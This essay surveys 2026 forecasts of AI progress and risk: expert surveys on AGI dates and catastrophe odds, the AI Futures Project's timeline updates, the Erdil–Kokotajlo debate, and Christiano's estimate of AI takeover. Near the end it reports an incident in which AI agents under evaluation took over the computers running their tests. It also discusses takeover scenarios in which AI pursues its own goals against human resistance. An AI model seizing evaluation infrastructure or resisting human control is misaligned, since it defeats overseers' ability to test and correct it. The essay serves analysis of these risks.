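One question on the panel asks people to place AI on a scale of past technologies, where credit cards are level 7, electricity 8, farming 9 and the rise of humans 10. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the average had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06. The experts therefore seem to be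 spreading their probability across the reference classes that writers on takeoff argue about.

The same survey, from April and May 2026, asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than 90 percent of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would come before 2039 if it happens, which implies roughly a 20 percent chance overall. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

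Surveys of AI researchers have produced similar dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. They also cite research showing that people have long tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, so the 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years may partly reflect that habit.

On a shorter-term question, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. AI had nearly reached that level before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same reliability. Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a test on which AI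 scored lower than they had expected.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these estimates in May and June.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
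| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median expert thinks a catastrophe this century is unlikely. Some experts expect that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one happens.

None of these figures is a forecast of takeover. An AI could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and people could use AI to cause a catastrophe that left nobody in charge. A question about democracy is more relevant to takeover by people. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. But that could happen through ordinary politics over many years, and without anyone gaining control of the world.

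Small differences in wording can also matter. The panel's first report gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description. A critic pointed out the difference. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

Forecasters may soon get more help from AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested it on them about a year earlier. Most questions about takeover are conditional, and there are no past takeovers to score the answers against.

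### When AI might be able to do it

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, said its forecasts had hardly changed. The group added in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that better methods had made it somewhat more confident. It changed its mind less than three months later.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, and he gave only a 50 percent chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

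Their main reason was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier speed. AI accounted for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so the AI Futures Project put the speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. In August, the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

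The group sees this surprise as a reason to doubt the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1, AI's share of the speed-up would be only 0.08, which would leave little to explain. METR also described the 80 percent as a guess.

The group used several methods to turn the estimate into a date. It got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line. It got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do, and mid-2028 by extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The group's own forecasting model gave February 2027 when it kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November.

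This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods, like three linked conquests, are not independent. Several of them use data from one company, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them. The February date is also weak because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures that had matched events, in a model that had just predicted events badly. When the group also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates became later.

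Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November, he gave a roughly 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He mainly disputes the model of the feedback loop, because he thinks there is too little evidence that a fixed supply of chips could support one through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

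Erdil used to rely much more on history. In an earlier podcast with Barnett, he said that before he knew much about AI, he might have said economic growth of 30 percent a year was 200 years away, based only on the past record. By late 2023 he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years off, and by the time of the podcast, about 30. The fast growth of AI companies' revenue had persuaded him more than their success in mathematics.

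Erdil explained his caution with an argument from evolution. Computers needed about 100,000 times as much computing power to match the world chess champion as to match a decent club player. Human brains don't differ nearly that much, so Erdil infers that evolution never refined people for chess, which makes it fairly easy for machines. Nearly everyone can carry out a plan and adjust it when something goes wrong, so evolution presumably did refine those abilities, and he expected them to be harder for AI. Yudkowsky also draws on human evolution, but to argue that intelligence can jump suddenly.

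Matthew Barnett, who had also disputed Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, asked Erdil why he did not "update all the way". If forecasters can predict that new evidence will keep moving their dates earlier, they should move them now. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. He has since moved his date to 2040, which strengthens Barnett's criticism. Kokotajlo and Lifland are less open to it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that in 2025 they moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

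Other forecasters have moved in the same direction as Erdil. Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying his median date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He argues that they should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies described their own progress.

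### Whether AI would take over

Forecasts of takeover itself are rarer. Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, made one in three public lectures in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

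Paul Christiano thinks the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice because people will be more careful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also gives about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This second estimate covers only whether AI could overthrow the government, not whether it would.

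Christiano's lectures are more consistent with his older view than they may seem. He always expected gradual change to be very fast by ordinary standards, and useful but weaker systems did come first. He has changed his estimate of how soon the dangerous stage will come.

He says that no quantitative model or reference class can supply the probability of takeover, so any figure is a personal opinion. He does use a very recent precedent, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation at the company Hugging Face. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The case is a closer analogy than Cortés because it involves real AI systems on real computers, but it lacks those two features, which a takeover would need.

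Lifland, who leads the AI Futures Project's forecasting, has said he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Replying to a similar remark, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something more like gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz avoids this confusion by listing milestones separately, including the point of no return and a visible takeover. He thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

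| Forecaster | Event | Estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% | Recent trends and a model |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any expert before 2029 | About 20% | Doubts about the feedback model |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Judgement |
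| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% | Judgement |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | About 50% | Judgement and recent incidents |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than they first appear to. Suppose one forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of overwhelmingly capable AI before 2029 and another sees a 20 percent chance. If both think such an AI would have a 30 percent chance of trying to take over and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tried, their estimates of a takeover are 7.5 and 3 percent. If both instead put the chance of it trying at 1 percent, the estimates fall to 0.25 and 0.1 percent. In this example, changing the forecast of the AI's behaviour alters the estimate by a factor of 30, compared with 2.5 for the forecast of capability.

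Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about AI behaviour, including how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Conquests and coups help little with that question because everyone in them was human. Some of the disagreement about capability should be settled sooner. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.
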